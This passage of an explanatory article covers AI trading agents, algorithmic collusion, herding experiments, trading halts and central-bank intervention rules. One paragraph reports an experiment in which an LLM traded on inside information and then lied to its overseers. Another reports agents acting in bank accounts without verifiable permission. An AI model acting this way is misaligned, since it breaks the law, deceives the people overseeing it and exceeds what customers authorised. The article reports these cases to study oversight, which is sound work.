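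If Q, the program's score for staying, starts at the correct value of 1.2, one default reduces it to 1.08 and a second in a row to 0.972. Redeeming now has the higher score, so the program redeems. It gets no new evidence that staying is better until it stays again, which takes about 100 rounds on average if it tries the lower-scoring action in only 1% of rounds. When many programs have learned this way, they redeem together, and the fund has to pay out even though its investment is sound.

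The LLM investors failed differently. In the middle range, models with identical instructions made different predictions about what the others would do, and some redeemed while others stayed. This counts against the claim that copies of one model must all act alike. But the disagreement may partly reflect the randomness with which LLMs usually choose their words, and a firm could reduce that randomness. The experimenters also inferred these predictions from the models' written reasoning, which may not match how the models decided.

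Anand and colleagues compare the programs with theoretical predictions for rational investors. Real people also panic, so the results don't establish that AI investors would cause more runs than the people they replace. The results do give a board a reason to ask how a system learned. The Q-learning investors were the more consistent of the two kinds and would have looked dependable in a test without defaults, but the possibility of default led them to drain sound funds. Anand and colleagues also cite a study by Yang in which two Q-learning programs set off a speculative attack on a currency.

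### Trading programs that learn to collude

Learning programs can also harm a market by trading too little. In their working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulate a market in which several Q-learning speculators have information about an asset's true value. The programs learn to earn more than they should under competition, although they exchange no messages and nobody has told them to cooperate.

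In a hypothetical example, a share costs $100, but two speculators know it is worth $112. Each share either of them buys raises the price by one cent, and for simplicity both pay the final price.

| | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 400 | $108 | $1,600 |
| They hold back | 300 | $106 | $1,800 |

Holding back is hard to sustain, because a speculator who bought 450 shares while the other bought 300 would make $2,025. Dou, Goldstein and Ji find two ways that programs can still hold back. Sometimes they learn to trade cautiously while the price stays in its usual range and aggressively once it leaves that range, which punishes whoever bought too much. In other conditions they learn badly, because a few unlucky results make aggressive trading look unprofitable and the programs stop trying it. Anand and colleagues note that this resembles the way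 investors in the fund game stopped choosing to stay.

Either way, collusion makes prices less informative and reduces liquidity in the simulations. In the example, the price ends $6 below the true value instead of $4. The experiment is a simplified market with few informed traders, so it can't establish how common such behaviour is on real exchanges. Competitors with the same information who had not learned to hold back would erode the profits from collusion.

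Approving orders one by one would be a poor defence against this, because a reviewer would see a series of modest purchases, each legal and apparently prudent. The pattern appears only when someone compares several firms' behaviour over a long period, which is a job for a regulator with access to all their trades.

Reviewing trades afterwards is also less reliable if the system supplies its own account of what it did. Danielsson and Uthemann describe an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn in which an LLM was instructed to maximise profit and obey securities law. When given inside information, it traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers. A reviewer would therefore need records that the trading system cannot write or alter.

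### Do AI traders follow the herd?

Herding is when many traders make the same trade at once because they follow the same signals or each other. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, published through the Federal Reserve, the economists Hansen and Lee tested whether LLMs follow each other. They repeated other economists' laboratory experiments, replacing the human participants with LLMs.

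In the basic experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. Each trader in turn receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. The price starts at 50. If the first trader's signal points to 100 and they buy, the price rises to 70 to reflect that signal. Suppose the second trader's signal points to 0. The two signals cancel out, so the asset is worth 50 on average and the second trader should sell at 70. A second trader who buys because the first one did is following the herd and will lose money on average.

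If the price stayed at 50, however, a third trader with a bad signal would be right to buy after two purchases, because the trader would still see a 70% chance that the asset is worth 100. Whether following others is a mistake therefore depends on how fully the price already reflects what they know.

Hansen and Lee found that LLMs relied more on their private signals than people did and made more rational choices. This suggests that AI advice could reduce bubbles that grow because people buy what others are buying. However, when explicitly told to maximise profit, the models could be led to herd in versions of the experiment where herding was profitable. They also reproduced some human biases.

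The experiment gives each trader a separate signal, but critics of AI trading fear that separate signals will disappear. Suppose 100 traders each act on their own signal, which is right 70% of the time. About 30 will be wrong, and the chance that more than half are wrong is below one in ten thousand. If all 100 use the same signal, there is a 30% chance that they are all wrong at once. An LLM that relies on its own data instead of following the crowd offers no protection if the crowd has the same data.

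The fund game fits this reading, since its LLM investors did not copy each other but all redeemed when the prospects they could all see were clearly poor. The experiments suggest that imitation is less likely to cause trouble among LLMs than among people. Laboratory experiments cannot show how far real trading firms will come to share data, suppliers and models. The evidence on Q-learning programs is less reassuring, because their shared way of learning was enough to push them in the same direction.

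### The warnings of November 2026

Central bankers have paid most attention to the risks of shared data and models. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, discussed these risks in Milan on 16 November (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he argued that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond to news in similar ways. A flaw common to those models, or false information fed to them, could then disrupt a whole market. He also warned that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, but said that generative AI, which includes LLMs, was not yet widely used for autonomous trading.

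CNA reports that 87% of contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system. This is weak evidence about herding, because respondents were also thinking of cyberattacks, the debt funding AI investment and a possible fall in technology shares.

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has raised similar concerns since at least May 2024, when he described "deep trading agents" that might collude in ways that evade detection or amplify a shock, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, though herding could become one, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By 12 November 2026 he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply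 of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The dangers he lists have changed little since 2024 and closely match those in the simulations. These are reasoned warnings about what agents might do, and none of the reports describes a market disruption caused by AI herding.

Business Quarter reports that the committee's own assessment that month also considered many agents at different institutions reacting to similar information. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the Bank is using simulations to study herding and sell-offs under stress. Published accounts describe the purpose of this work but give no results.

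Barr's warning about bank deposits may be the most immediate, because it doesn't require anyone to let an AI agent trade. A customer might ask an agent to keep their savings wherever the bank pays the most interest. The agent could detect a better rate or signs of strain at the bank and move the money at once, leaving the bank and its regulators less time to respond. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a person who might have been too slow to withdraw becomes an investor who always gets out. EconoTimes reports Barr as saying that major banks have already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable customer permission.

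## Do automatic trading halts steady prices?

Trading halts are the most widely accepted kind of automated intervention. Stock exchanges publish the size of the fall that triggers a halt, which then begins without anyone's approval. Halts are meant to give people time to find out what is happening and to let new buyers arrive, as they did during the five-second pause of 2010. Halts are good at preventing trades at absurd prices, but the evidence that they steady a whole market is much weaker. China's experience in 2016 suggests a badly designed halt can make a fall worse.

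### Halting the whole American market

The American circuit breaker compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors, sets out three levels. The third column below applies them to an imaginary previous close of 6,000.

| Level | Fall | Index reaches | Before 15:25 | From 15:25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
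| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

If the index recovers after a Level 1 halt and then falls by 7% again, trading continues unless the fall reaches the next level. The markets for shares, options and futures stop together, as JD Supra explains, so traders can't move their selling from one to another.

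Ordinary daily falls are well short of these thresholds. The S&P 500's 3.7% fall on 20 November 2026, reported by Troise and Veiga in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (2026), was only about halfway to Level 1. *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a guide from the broker moomoo, lists market-wide halts on one day in 1997 and then four times in March 2020. All four halts in 2020 were at Level 1, which is consistent with the pauses having helped, but one-day falls of 13%, the Level 2 threshold, are so rare that this is weak evidence.

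Smaller falls used to trigger halts. In the late 1990s the New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for 30 minutes when the Dow Jones index fell 350 points, which by 1998 was only about 4%. The SEC then approved triggers that required much larger falls, because of concern that early halts might cause panic selling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*.

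### Price bands for single shares

A single share can collapse while the index barely moves. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency approved trading pauses for individual shares on a trial basis in June 2010, a month after the Flash Crash, and approved a replacement called limit up-limit down on 31 May 2012. The replacement sets a moving price band for each share and blocks any trade outside it.

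The middle of the band is the reference price, R, which is the average price of eligible trades over the past five minutes, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains. For large companies the band is normally 5% on either side:

lower band = 0.95 × R, upper band = 1.05 × R.

Many smaller companies have a 10% band, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules*.

An example on the official LULD Plan website uses a price of $25.00, which gives bands of $23.75 and $26.25. Suppose at 11:00:00 a large seller fills every bid from $25.00 down to $23.75 and offers another 10,000 shares at $23.75. The next bid, $23.60, is below the lower band, so no exchange may complete the trade, and the share enters a "limit state". If buyers take all 10,000 shares or the seller cancels the order within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise, at 11:00:15 the share's main exchange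 declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

Under this rule, Accenture shares could not have traded at one cent in 2010. With a reference price of $40, the lowest permitted price would have been $38.

The bands do much less against a steady decline, because the reference price falls with the market. If a share loses 1% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 2.5% above the latest price, so the share never reaches a 5% band and could lose about a quarter of its value in half an hour without a pause. The bands protect against sudden gaps in the order book, and the market-wide breaker covers long falls only if they affect the whole index.

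### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, based on the CSI 300, an index of the 300 largest companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% move in the index in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day, according to China Daily (2016).

On Monday 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, share prices fell 7% and the breaker closed the market in the afternoon, as BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016) records. On Thursday 7 January the index hit the 5% threshold soon after the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within one minute, according to the broadcaster DW, and the market closed about half an hour into the morning. By then Shanghai shares had lost 12% since 31 December and Shenzhen shares 15%.

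That night the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the national markets regulator, decided to suspend the breaker from Friday, after four trading days in force. The regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said its negative effect had outweighed its positive effect, according to China Economic Review's *Mainland stock exchanges suspend circuit breaker after disastrous first week*.

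Reuters reported in *China suspends market circuit breaker mechanism after stock market rout* that analysts blamed the thresholds, which they considered too low and too close together. An index that starts at 100 and falls to China's first threshold, 95, has to lose only another 2.1% to reach the second, 93. In the American system, an index at the first threshold has to lose another 6.5% to reach the second. China's second threshold, unlike America's, also stopped trading until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell that Thursday had a strong reason to do so as soon as the first pause ended.

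The software followed its rule correctly on both days, so an official checking each halt against the rule would have approved them. The regulator had to change the rule itself, and it did so quickly, but it could not restore the trading hours investors had already lost.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

When traders expect a halt, they hurry to sell before it, and their selling pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. An investor who may soon be unable to sell has a good reason to hold fewer shares now, even if they think the price is fair.

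The most detailed evidence for the effect comes from *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) by Chen and colleagues, which 김 (2025) summarises. They model a market with one share and one bond, with and without a breaker, in which one investor expects growth to continue and the other expects prices to return to a long-run average. In the model, the breaker lowers the share price and makes it swing more, especially as it nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Investors are worse off overall, especially cautious ones, but the breaker can help if the market contains many irrational speculators. Chen and colleagues also found the model's main predicted patterns in S&P 500 futures prices from April 2013 to December 2020.

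A fast fall near a threshold does not by itself establish a magnet effect, because prices about to reach −7% will usually be falling fast at −6% whether or not a breaker exists. A good test would compare these falls with similar ones that had no threshold nearby. China's breaker provides little evidence because it was in force for only four trading days, which limits any study of it, including the one by Jian and colleagues (2020) using index futures.

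Markets also approach a threshold and turn back. On 23 November 2026, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell by as much as 5.8%, with a market-wide halt due at 8%, but was down only 3.2% shortly before the close, according to IBTimes Australia's *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). Days like this don't rule out a magnet effect, but they show that other forces can outweigh it. The effect is probably real, and most dangerous where thresholds are close together and the second one closes the market for the day.

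### When one market stops and another keeps trading

A currency future fixes the price today for a later exchange of currencies, while a spot trade exchanges them almost immediately. The two prices normally move together. When the pound fell on 7 October 2016, CME halted trading in its pound futures while spot trading continued. The times and prices below come from the BIS report.

| London time | Pound futures on CME | Spot market |
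|---|---|---|
| 00:07:15 | Ten-second pause begins | Pound at $1.24; spread widens sharply |
| 00:07:29 | Price reaches its floor of $1.2217 | Pound still falling |
| 00:07:41 | Floor still in force | Pound trades at $1.1491 |
| 00:09:29 | Two-minute halt begins | Pound reaches its low against the euro 20 seconds later |
| 00:11:29 | Trading resumes with a lower floor | Few orders on either side |
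| 00:11:57 | Another ten-second pause | Order books recover by about 00:20 |

At 00:07:41 the futures floor was about 6% above the price at which pounds were selling elsewhere. CME had prevented very low prices on its own exchange, but had also made its price less useful to everyone else. Some market makers rely on CME futures to set their quotes in the spot market and to offset the risk of what they buy. The BIS concludes that the halts may therefore have made the spot market worse, although it can't separate their effect from that of the large price falls just before them.

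Dealers amplified the crash in sterling by leaving the market, according to the FCA's *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash*. The BIS found that they stayed away for two to 30 minutes, and that many of their systems needed a manager's approval to restart. As in the 2010 Flash Crash, checks that protected individual firms kept buyers out of the market.

Much of the selling was also the kind that a pause does little to prevent. Banks that trade currency options often have to sell more pounds as the pound falls, to limit their losses. Some of their customers had also left standing instructions to sell at set prices. The BIS estimates that these two sources together could have required about £3.5 billion of sales as the pound fell, compared with just over £2 billion traded between 00:05 and 00:15 on the two platforms it studied. These sellers were responding to the price, so a pause would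 not have changed their orders unless it brought in buyers.

A halt across the whole currency market would have avoided the split between futures and spot, but no such halt exists. Most currency trading is over the counter, meaning that two parties deal directly or through one of many platforms. Nobody keeps a combined record of trades that could supply a common trigger price, and no single exchange or regulator has authority over all the banks and platforms in different countries. CME and the Reuters platform were probably the two most important venues that night, but each normally handles only about 5–10% of sterling trading.

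### South Korea's record year

South Korea's exchange, which uses two kinds of halt, provides many more examples from 2026. A "sidecar" suspends program trading (orders that computers send in response to moves in index futures) for five minutes when KOSPI 200 futures have moved by at least 5% for one minute. Ordinary orders and futures trading continue. A circuit breaker stops the whole market for 20 minutes once the KOSPI has been down 8% for a minute, with further thresholds at 15% and 20%.

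Almost three months passed between the KOSPI's sell-side sidecar on 5 November 2025 and the next one on 2 February 2026, according to Han's *Sell-side sidecar activated on Kospi after index futures post steep fall* (2026). But by 23 September 2026, the KOSPI had recorded 49 sidecars for the year, including those that followed sharp rises. The previous record was 26, during the financial crisis of 2008, according to Im's *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (2026).

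Critics argue that traders rush to place orders as the threshold approaches, and that orders build up during the suspension and then flood the market. On 28 and 29 July, sidecars failed to stop falls that went on to trigger circuit breakers. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) also quotes economist Shin Se-don, who regarded the sell-off as an inevitable correction after the market had overheated. Both views may be right, because a five-minute pause in one type of trading doesn't change the underlying value of an overpriced share.

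The circuit breakers have a mixed record. The table covers four of the year's halts.

| Date in 2026 | At or near the halt | Later that day |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | −8.19% | −6.71% at 14:42 |
| 28 July | More than −8% | −10.84% at the close |
| 15 October | More than −8% | −7.57% at the close |
| 6 November | More than −8% | −6.02% at the close |

The June figures come from The Korea Herald's *Kospi triggers circuit breaker after plunging more than 8%*, the July figures from Korea JoongAng Daily's *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market*, the October figures from UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026), and the November figures from IBTimes Australia's *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker*. After three of the four halts, the index later stood above the trigger level, but it might have recovered without a halt. The November halt also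 coincided with an emergency government meeting. The July halt is the clearest failure because the index kept falling after trading resumed and the exchange had to halt trading again the next day, as The Korea Times reported in *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

Part of the selling came from funds that had to sell. Korean brokerages blamed margin calls and leveraged funds, among other causes, according to Financial News (2026). Suppose a fund that promises twice the daily return of one share has 100 billion won of investors' money and 200 billion won of exposure to the share. If the share falls 8%, the exposure shrinks to 184 billion won and the investors' money to 84 billion. The fund must then cut its exposure by 16 billion won, to 168 billion, to restore the two-to-one ratio. A halt can postpone this sale but doesn't remove the need for it. Tighter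 rules on the funds address the cause more directly. From 19 August, Korea's regulator required investors to complete a mock trading session before buying such products, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026).

### When a halt can run without approval

A brief halt needs less judgement than a purchase. Im notes that the sidecar can't easily distinguish a real threat to the market from a short-lived imbalance caused by one large program trade. That distinction is crucial for a central bank deciding whether to spend its reserves. A 15-minute pause is tolerable in both cases, because an unnecessary one delays trading by only 15 minutes.

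This argument holds only while the halt is short and easy to reverse. Closing the market for the day is a much bigger decision. Under the American rule, this takes a 20% fall, while under China's it took only 7%. The trigger should also be public, so that traders can plan for it and anyone can check that the exchange followed its own rule. Publishing the thresholds makes a magnet effect possible, so they should be set far apart. Keeping them secret would be a poor solution, because traders would try to guess them.

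The halt must also cover the markets that traders use as substitutes. When Thailand's exchange stopped trading after an 8.01% fall on 4 March 2026, it halted index futures, index options and single-share futures as well as shares, according to MGR Online's *ตลท.สั่งหยุดการซื้อขายหลักทรัพย์ชั่วคราวก่อนปิดตลาดภาคเช้า หลังหุ้นไทยร่วง 117 จุด* (2026). Complete coverage is rarely possible. For example, American funds that hold Korean shares may keep trading while Seoul is closed. Complete coverage is much harder still in currency markets, so an authority that wants to steady an exchange rate usually has to buy or sell currency.

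People still have to review the rule, even if nobody reviews each halt. According to Lee, the United States abolished its sidecars in 1999 after the SEC found that trading halts could interfere with how prices form. South Korea's current sidecar rules date from 2001, before high-frequency trading became common.

By 23 November 2026 South Korea's KOSPI was 48% below its June peak, and small investors were calling for the government to use its 100 trillion won market stabilisation programme. Trading halts had started automatically all year, but officials still had to decide whether to spend the programme's money on purchases.

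## How have public authorities fared with fixed intervention rules?

South Korea's officials kept for themselves the decision to spend public money on shares. Other authorities have committed, at least for a time, to trade whenever a stated condition was met, so nobody had to decide on the day whether to act. Some left the trading to software and others to their own staff.

An authority can commit itself to trading a fixed quantity, such as an auction of $180 million, and let the market set the price, or it can commit itself to a price and trade whatever quantity that takes. A quantity rule limits what it can spend at each step, but the exchange rate may end up anywhere. Under a price rule, firms know roughly what a dollar will cost them next month, but the authority doesn't know how much it will have to trade to hold that price.

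### Colombia's 4% rule

Colombia's central bank ran a quantity rule for about ten years. It had no target for the level of the floating peso but wanted to dampen sharp swings. Kuersteiner, Phillips and Villamizar-Villegas (2016) studied the rule in *Effective Sterilized Foreign Exchange Intervention?*, using the bank's own records from December 2001 to February 2012.

After trading closed at 13:00, the bank compared the day's average exchange rate with the average of the past 20 days. If the two differed by more than a set percentage, usually 4%, it auctioned currency options the next morning, normally $180 million worth. Suppose the 20-day average was 2,000 pesos to the dollar. If the daily average was below 1,920, the peso had strengthened too fast, so the bank auctioned put options, which gave holders the right to sell it dollars. If the daily average was above 2,080, it auctioned call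 options, which gave holders the right to buy dollars from it. Options lasted a month, and holders could use them only on days when the rate was still beyond the threshold. The bank held no new auction while earlier options of that type were outstanding.

The rule used a whole day's average price, which settled whose price counted because one freak trade could hardly trigger intervention. Over the decade the bank held 38 auctions, bought $2.37 billion and sold $2.33 billion.

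It is usually very hard to tell whether an intervention worked, because officials step in when a currency is already in trouble. If it keeps falling, it might have fallen further without them. Colombia's threshold offered a way round this. If e is the day's average rate, ē the 20-day average and r the threshold (0.04 for 4%), the bank's trigger was

X = (e − ē) / (r × ē).

The bank issued calls when X rose above 1 and puts when it fell below −1. A day with X at −1.02 is almost the same as a day with X at −0.98, except that an auction follows the first. Traders couldn't know until the close which kind of day it was. Kuersteiner and colleagues therefore measured

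effect = average outcome just past the threshold − average outcome just short of it,

by fitting a line to the outcomes on each side, giving most weight to the nearest days, and taking the gap between the lines where they meet the threshold. The method fails if traders can push the rate over the line on purpose. That would leave suspiciously many days just past it, and a test for such bunching found none.

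When the rule led the bank to offer to buy dollars, the dollar was worth 0.8% more pesos the next day than it was after the rule came close to triggering an offer but didn't. The gap grew to about 2% after a week and disappeared within two to three weeks. The effect was large for the amount involved, since the bank issued an average of $116 million of options each time, about 0.5% of a month's currency trading. Most of the effect also came early, as the peso had already moved by 0.7% at 08:00, before the auction opened. Kuersteiner and colleagues found no measurable effect when holders used their options on later days. Knowing that the bank would act therefore seems to have moved the price more than the purchases did.

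The rule did much worse when the peso was falling, which is when a country usually most wants help. The day after the bank offered to sell dollars, the peso was 0.3% weaker, although the sales were meant to strengthen it. It strengthened after about five days, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on heavily.

Some of the fading may come from the method. A day that narrowly missed the threshold was often soon followed by an auction, and within ten days the two groups had received similar amounts of put options. The comparison therefore measures the effect of intervening now instead of a little later, and the gap would tend to close even if the interventions had lasting effects. Kuersteiner and colleagues instead argue, with support from data on capital flows, that foreign investors moved money until the rate was back where it started.

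They also conclude that capital controls, legal limits on moving money across the border, made intervention more powerful. The evidence is indirect. They split the decade according to whether investors earned the same return on American bonds as on Colombian ones after insuring against exchange-rate changes. If the returns differ, something is stopping investors from exploiting the gap. Buying dollars moved the rate by about 2% when returns differed and by less, though still noticeably, from mid-2003 to mid-2008, when they were about equal. But Colombia's two sets of legal controls ran from December 2004 to June 2006 and from May 2007 to October 2008, almost entirely inside the period of equal returns. Before 2003 the obstacle was probably a thin market for currency insurance. The result is evidence that intervention works better when investors can't easily trade against it, whatever the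 reason, but it is weak evidence about the effect of controls.

The rule also missed slow, steady moves, because the 20-day average follows the market. If the dollar gains 0.3% a day, it stays only about 3% above its average and never reaches the 4% threshold, yet after 60 trading days it costs 20% more pesos. The price bands on American shares have the same weakness. In Colombia this was deliberate, since the bank was trying to slow the peso's movements and had no view on what its level should be.

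The board repeatedly changed or suspended the rule. It moved the threshold to 2% in December 2005 and to 5% in October 2008. It suspended the rule for some months in 2008 and again from October 2009 to October 2011 because it didn't want to sell dollars while the peso was strengthening. During those suspensions, it bought dollars at its own discretion. It ended the rule for good in February 2012.

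### A threshold that moves with risk

A 4% gap is extraordinary in a quiet year but fairly ordinary in a crisis, so any fixed percentage will eventually look wrong. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Foreign Exchange Intervention Rule for Central Banks*, Lafarguette and Veyrune (2021) propose fixing the probability of intervention instead. This is the risk-based rule mentioned in the first section.

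The central bank chooses a probability, say 5%. Each day a statistical model estimates how likely the next day's possible exchange-rate changes are, using recent volatility and other market data. If r is the change that then occurs and Q(θ) is the value that the model gives a probability θ of falling below, the bank intervenes when

r < Q(0.05) or r > Q(0.95).

The table compares this with a fixed trigger of 2% a day. For simplicity, the table uses a bell curve for daily changes, while Lafarguette and Veyrune use a lopsided distribution in which extreme days are more common.

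| | Quiet market (standard deviation 0.5%) | Turbulent market (standard deviation 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Move that triggers the risk-based rule | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| Chance that it triggers on a given day | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that the fixed 2% rule triggers | Less than 0.01% | 32% |

With a 10% chance of intervening each day, the bank would intervene about 25 times in a year of 250 trading days, buying foreign currency roughly half the time and selling it the other half. At $50 million per intervention, it would sell about $625 million a year and buy back a similar amount. A board can budget for that, although a bad year could bring more sales than purchases. With the fixed trigger, the bank might spend nothing for years and then intervene every third day.

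Lafarguette and Veyrune argue that their rule also resists speculation better than a fixed threshold. When the trigger is always 2%, firms know that the central bank will absorb any move beyond that, however volatile the market, so they have less reason to insure themselves. A moving threshold always leaves them with the same share of the risk. The paper comes with its computer code, so a trader who knew the bank's model could work out the threshold every morning, but the rule would still offer protection because speculators would have less to gain.

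The drawback is that support can become harder to trigger as a crisis continues. On the first day, the model still reflects the calm period before the crisis, so a 2% fall brings support. A week later the threshold has widened, and a 3% fall may bring none. The wider threshold is reasonable if the currency really has lost value and needs to settle lower, but unhelpful if the market has simply stopped working for two weeks.

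Lafarguette and Veyrune tested the rule only in a backtest on Mexican data from 2008 to 2016. They describe it as one input to officials' decisions and leave open how much weight it should carry. Central banks are similarly cautious. In a survey Lafarguette and Veyrune cite, only six of 21 emerging-market central banks regularly used an intervention rule, and four more did so occasionally.

### Russia's ceiling in the order book

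Russia's central bank went further in March 2002 and promised a price, though only for a day at a time. Banks traded roubles for dollars on an electronic exchange in Moscow in a single one-hour session. At the start of the session, the central bank posted a very large limit order to sell dollars. From 4 March, the order's price was 30.9950 roubles per dollar. While any of the order remained, no buyer had a reason to pay more, so it put a floor under the rouble.

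*Exchange Rate Management in Emerging Markets* (Melvin, Menkhoff and Schmeling, 2009) uses the complete order book for 1 to 22 March, a period in which the central bank intervened on the five trading days from 1 to 7 March. People chose the price each morning, and the exchange's software handled everything after that. The central bank was party to nearly 2,700 trades over the five sessions, or about one every seven seconds.

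Volatility, measured in 30-second steps, was higher than usual for a minute or two after trades with the central bank, and the spread widened briefly. Over an intervention day as a whole, though, volatility and the spread were both lower than on other days. These findings are consistent because traders treat a visible intervention as news and adjust to it, but for the rest of the hour they know that the dollar won't rise past a certain point. An ordinary order between private banks also had only about half its usual lasting effect on the price.

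Five days is a small sample, and all the comparison days came later, so anything else that changed in mid-March would distort the result. A ceiling that holds also reduces volatility almost by definition, but it is harder to tell whether the central bank calmed the market or only postponed a fall in the rouble.

Some banks were betting that the rouble would fall. Banks in Moscow and St Petersburg, which see the orders of Russia's largest companies and tend to hear about policy sooner, bought more dollars as the price neared the ceiling, while banks elsewhere did the opposite. The central bank sold about $338 million that week, roughly 1% of its reserves, and the sales accelerated late on 7 March. It then stopped offering dollars at 30.9950 and let the price rise to 31.1, so a bank that had bought at the ceiling made 0.3% almost overnight. If every buyer held on until then, together they gained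 about $1.1 million at the central bank's expense, a small loss for a week of calm. Melvin and colleagues call the episode a "mini speculative attack".

They also doubt that a country with open markets could copy the arrangement. Foreigners couldn't trade on the Moscow exchange, and exporters had to sell half their foreign earnings to the central bank. In an open market such as the pound's in 2016, a floor on one platform would have done little to support the currency. An earlier version of the study, *Automating Exchange Rate Target Zones* (2008), called the arrangement a target zone, after a theory of currency bands. The published version dropped the term because the theory assumes that capital can move freely.

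### Hong Kong at 7.75 and 7.85

Hong Kong has an open capital market and has linked its currency to the US dollar for four decades. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), in effect its central bank, must sell Hong Kong dollars at 7.75 per US dollar to any bank that asks, and buy them at 7.85. The banks start each trade, so the HKMA doesn't have to detect a crisis or decide which platform's price to use.

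Hong Kong relies on its interventions to change domestic interest rates, whereas other central banks sterilise theirs to protect those rates. According to HKMA's *Monetary Stability*, when banks buy Hong Kong dollars at 7.75, their balances at the HKMA grow. Money becomes more plentiful and local interest rates fall, which makes the currency less attractive to hold and pushes it back into the band. Sales at 7.85 have the opposite effect.

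Both halves of the mechanism operated in 2025. Demand for Hong Kong shares and a general rise in Asian currencies pushed the rate to 7.75 four times in early May. HKMA (2025) put the resulting inflow at HK$129.4 billion. During May the banks' balances rose from HK$44.6 billion to HK$173.4 billion, and the overnight interest rate fell almost to zero.

That made it profitable to borrow Hong Kong dollars and swap them for US dollars, which paid more than 4%. The band made this carry trade safer. Someone who bought US dollars at 7.80 would lose at most 0.64% if the rate went to 7.75, provided the HKMA kept its promise. Two months' interest would cover that loss. So many traders did this that the Hong Kong dollar fell to 7.85 on 25 June, New York time. Between then and 13 August, banks used the HKMA's offer 12 times and sold it HK$119.95 billion, according to the Exchange Fund Advisory Committee's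 *Report on Currency Board Operations* (2025). The banks' balances shrank to about HK$54 billion, interest rates rose and the selling stopped.

Ten of the 12 episodes took place during New York trading hours, when it is evening or night in Hong Kong. Case-by-case approval would have required someone to be available at those hours to authorise something the HKMA had already promised to do.

The HKMA made about HK$1.5 billion before interest, having bought US dollars at 7.75 and sold most of them at 7.85. But the average rate on new mortgages rose from 2.10% in June to 3.31% in August, although the Federal Reserve had not changed its rate. A rule that holds the exchange rate steady moves the instability elsewhere, and in Hong Kong borrowers bear it. Much of the summer selling that the rule corrected was also a side effect of its own intervention in May.

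The promise is credible partly because the HKMA holds enough US dollar assets to cover all the money it has issued. Few central banks with a peg hold enough to do this. At the end of 2025 the HKMA's assets were worth about 110% of the monetary base, which consists of banknotes, coins, the banks' balances and the HKMA's own short-term debt. They would not cover a flight by every depositor, because bank deposits are much larger than the monetary base.

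### The end of the Swiss floor

Switzerland kept a floor under the euro's exchange rate against the franc for more than three years, then ended it in one morning. The Swiss National Bank (SNB) announced in September 2011, when investors worried about the euro were buying francs, that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs. It enforced the floor by buying foreign currency with newly created francs, so speculators could not break it by exhausting the bank's reserves.

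On 12 January 2015 the SNB's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said on Swiss television that the floor had to remain the cornerstone of the bank's policy. Three days later the SNB abolished the floor without warning. Within minutes the euro was trading below 0.90 francs on some platforms, and it ended the day near one franc. Swiss shares lost almost 9%. Alpari UK, a broker for small currency traders, became insolvent, and its American competitor FXCM needed an emergency loan of $300 million.

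The brokers' losses show how people had come to rely on the promise. Suppose a customer put down 2,400 francs to hold €100,000, worth 120,000 francs at the floor. This looked safe because the SNB had said that the euro could hardly get cheaper. At one franc to the euro, the position was worth 100,000 francs, a loss of 20,000. The deposit covered 2,400 francs of that, and if the customer couldn't pay the other 17,600, the broker had to.

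The Swiss National Bank (SNB) ended its floor of 1.20 francs per euro because the European Central Bank was about to start buying bonds on a huge scale, which would weaken the euro and oblige the SNB to buy ever more of it. The SNB already owned roughly half a trillion francs of foreign assets, which would lose value whenever the floor ended. It could not have given notice, because anyone who heard would have sold euros at 1.20 francs before the change took effect.

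A program instructed to defend 1.20 would have kept buying on 15 January, and nobody can know whether that would have been cheaper in the end. The harm from discretion is clearer. Firms and traders had planned around a public commitment that a few people could revoke overnight, and did revoke days after reaffirming it. The open-ended promise was also partly to blame, because it could only end by surprise. The Colombian board could suspend its auctions without bankrupting anybody because it had never promised an exchange rate.

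### The EU's carbon reserve

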